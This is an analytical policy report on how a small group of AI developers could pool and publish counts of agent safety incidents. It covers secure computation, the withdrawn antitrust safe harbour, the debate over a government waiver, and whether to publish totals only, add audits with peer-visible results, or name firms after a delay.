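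The method would work equally well for incident counts, but it would not stop a firm from misreporting them. If the largest firm enters 40 instead of 60, the servers add 40. An ordinary custodian might notice an odd figure and call the company, as staff at the oil and gas association IOGP can, but here nobody sees the individual figures. An auditor could check each number and sign it electronically before the firm submits it, but the auditor would then know the number.

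Secure computation also doesn't change what the total of 97 reveals about the largest firm, which is the same whether a trade association or a set of servers did the addition. In Boston, dozens of employers contributed data, so one employer could learn much less by subtracting its own. With five developers, the servers could run the p-percent test in secret before releasing the total, but if the total failed, there would be nothing to publish.

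### The antitrust safe harbour that ended in 2023

American antitrust law also limits data sharing, because it can help competitors coordinate. From the 1990s the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) offered a safe harbour for certain exchanges of price and cost data. They wrote it for health care, but companies in other industries relied on it too. The agencies would normally not challenge an exchange that met these conditions:

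- a third party ran it;
- the data were more than three months old;
- at least five firms contributed to each published statistic;
- no firm accounted for more than 25% of a statistic;
- nobody could identify a particular firm's data.

The five developers would have failed this test because the largest accounts for 62% of the total and the second-largest for just under 26%. The three founders alone would also have failed, because there were too few of them. The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023, calling it too permissive about information sharing, and the FTC followed in July.

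An exchange of information was never illegal just because it fell outside the safe harbour, and incident counts are less useful for fixing prices than data on prices or costs. Agent-hours are more sensitive than incident counts because they show how heavily a company uses its own AI and perhaps how much computing power it has. A custodian should therefore withhold each company's hours from the other members, even if it shares the rates.

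Companies lost more guidance in December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the agencies began consulting on a replacement in February 2026 and closed the comment period in May, but had not issued the replacement when the paper was written.

Officials have nevertheless indicated that safety work can go ahead under existing law. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division invited AI developers to bring him specific concerns. He also alluded to a 2014 policy statement under which companies can usually share technical information about cyber threats, such as warning signs and defences. A company can ask the department to review a proposed collaboration before it begins. A narrow exchange of incident counts resembles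 the sharing described in the 2014 statement, but Mondaq warns that the statement does not necessarily cover agreements about how fast to develop systems or when to release them.

### Whether the companies need a waiver

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about the law. Business Today reports that Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver to let AI companies coordinate on safety, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the three companies did not need one to work together.

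The companies may disagree partly because they have different activities in mind. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a waiver to let competitors discuss joint limits on the pace of development. A court could treat such limits as an agreement to restrict output, and Holland & Knight say existing federal safe harbours give only partial protection. Lehane was talking about the companies' current safety discussions. Both could be right, and neither position implies that the companies need a waiver to publish a total of incidents.

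PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies fear the proposal could strengthen the largest developers. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

A narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Lawmakers had added this bill to the annual defence bill by September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The Banks and Schiff bill would probably cover the incident counts, but it is less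 clear whether it would cover the proportion of activity monitored.

### Three designs for the same five firms

The custodian could publish totals only, add audits and let members see one another's results, or name the companies after a delay. The table applies each design to the five firms, with a six-month delay in the third.

| | Totals only | Audits and peer-visible results | Named results after a delay |
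|---|---|---|---|
| The public sees | 97 | 97, the list of members and a summary of the audits | 60, 25, 5, 4 and 3, with names, after six months |
| Members see | 97 | Each member's result at once | Each member's result after six months |
| Who can check the figures | The custodian, if it can see them | Auditors with access to logs | Auditors if the scheme requires them, and later journalists, researchers and victims |
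| Pressure on the largest firm | Almost none | From its competitors | From competitors, customers and the public |
| Main difficulty | Rivals can estimate its figure anyway | Sharing data among competitors, and the lack of a penalty | A stronger motive to understate |

Publishing only totals is the easiest design for companies to accept, but it is also the weakest. Its main attraction is confidentiality, and a total provides little of that when there are only five members. By the incentive argument, publishing only a total also gives a careless member no reason to correct its count.

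Audits address that problem if auditors recheck the alerts a firm dismissed instead of sampling agent-hours at random. Suppose the largest firm's agents ran for 10 million hours and caused 60 incidents, but the firm reported 40. An auditor who examined 10,000 random agent-hours would have only about a 6% chance of finding even one incident. Now suppose the firm's monitors raised 600 alerts, and its staff dismissed 560 of them, made up of 540 false alarms and the 20 unreported incidents. An auditor who rechecked 100 of the dismissed alerts would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one of the 20. Rechecking alerts would not expose incidents that never set one off.

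Auditors may soon have access for another reason. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have signed a voluntary White House accord. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the auditors assess whether a company's controls and detection systems work, and that a board committee reviews their reports. The auditors could also check the figures for a pooled report at little extra cost, although the accord has no formal enforcement.

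The auditors' independence is unsettled. A CNBC report, reprinted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, says nobody has decided how to fund the auditors, how much access they will have or who they will report to. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason, employees who fear for their jobs will tell an auditor less, and logs will not show everything those employees know.

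Letting members see one another's results would put pressure on the firm with 60 incidents, as INPO's grades do among nuclear operators. But nuclear operators share an insurer and would find it hard to leave INPO, whereas the planned authority has no known penalty. Its members also compete more directly, so they should see incident rates and audit grades rather than agent-hours or details of unreleased models. The companies could ask the Justice Department to review this exchange before it begins.

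Congress could supply the missing penalty. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would let the government block dangerous models. Two of them rely on independent verification organisations for testing. If either became law, a developer that misled its auditor might lose permission to release a model, which would matter far more than expulsion from a voluntary body.

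Publishing each company's figures under its name would give outsiders what they need to press individual companies. Delaying publication by six months would leave time to repair security flaws and would make the figures less useful to competitors. It would also let companies say that a bad figure describes a model they have already replaced, so a longer delay would make the figures much less useful to outsiders. Naming companies gives them a stronger motive to understate their figures, and a scheme that began with names and no audits might reward the company with the loosest definitions.

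For a group this small, it makes sense to start with audits and let the companies see one another's results, then publish names after perhaps a year, once auditors have compared how the companies count. The report could name companies from the start when it gives days to disclosure. The people a company notifies know which company it is and when they heard, so they can contradict a false notice date, and an auditor needs to check only the date of discovery.
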